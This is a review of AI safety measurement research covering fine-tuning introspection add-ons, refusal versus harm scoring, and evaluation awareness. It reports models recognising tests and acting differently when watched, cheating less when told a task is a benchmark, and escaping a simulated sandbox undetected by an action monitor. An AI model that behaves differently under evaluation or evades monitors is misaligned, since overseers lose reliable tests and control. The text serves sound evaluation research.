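In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their own unintended changes. They collected 213 fine-tuned models, most of which had no particular connection to safety research, and compared each with its original on 1,523 safety prompts, using a language model to score every reply from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. They then trained a small add-on that attaches to a fine-tuned model and makes it report whether it has become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories.

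Earlier add-ons learned to report behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The new one also reports side effects, and it processes the original model's activations separately from the changes that fine-tuning made. It generally performed better than the earlier design and worked on models and safety categories it wasn't trained on.

Yoshida and colleagues propose such reports as a lightweight first check before full testing. The training labels come from harmful compliance scores, so the add-on has not learned to report lost calibration or excessive refusal. The design also needs access to the fine-tuning change as a separate module, as in LoRA, so it won't work directly on a model whose original weights have all changed.

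### When safety measures disagree

Counting a model's refusals and judging the harm in its replies can give opposite impressions of its safety. Training against probes made models less harmful although they hardly ever refused, so a refusal count would have missed the gains. It would also have greatly overstated the harm in the replies that Mishra and colleagues audited.

Each reply needs two labels, one for whether it refuses and one for whether it gives harmful help. People should check a sample of the replies where automated judges disagree. Otherwise, training that only changes how refusals are worded could appear to change safety a lot.

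Internal signals also need to be compared with simpler checks, since the linear probe that Mishra and colleagues tested did no better than the model's own refusals or a text classifier. A probe is worth adding to the panel only if, at the same false-alarm rate, it finds problems that those checks miss.

### Models that recognise a test

Every behavioural test assumes that a model acts the same way in ordinary use. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of the runs of one AISI pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

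Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how a model reaches its answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A count of stance changes in the reasoning trace would miss any reconsideration that the model didn't write down.

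AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The tested version had its safeguards switched off.

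Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and when it does, the change can go in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's correct purpose shifted their results substantially, and telling them an incorrect purpose shifted the results substantially in the opposite direction.

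peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) found a much larger effect from a single sentence. In one environment that tempted models to cheat, adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but it suggests test results can become less reliable from one version to the next.

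*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own reviewers found internal signs that treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how those choices changed, which readers would need to know to correct the safety results.

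More safety training might teach a model to recognise typical test prompts. Attack success rates would then keep falling on the tests but not in deployment, and the developer would choose the wrong amount of training. None of these studies varied the amount of safety training, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A developer could check for test recognition by running three versions of each test at every checkpoint: the original, one with a sentence announcing a test, and one rebuilt from real user requests. If the differences between versions grew with the amount of safety training, and grew faster than in the controls, part of the apparent safety gain would probably come from the model recognising the test. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly, and a natural extension would be to measure that gap for each amount of safety training.
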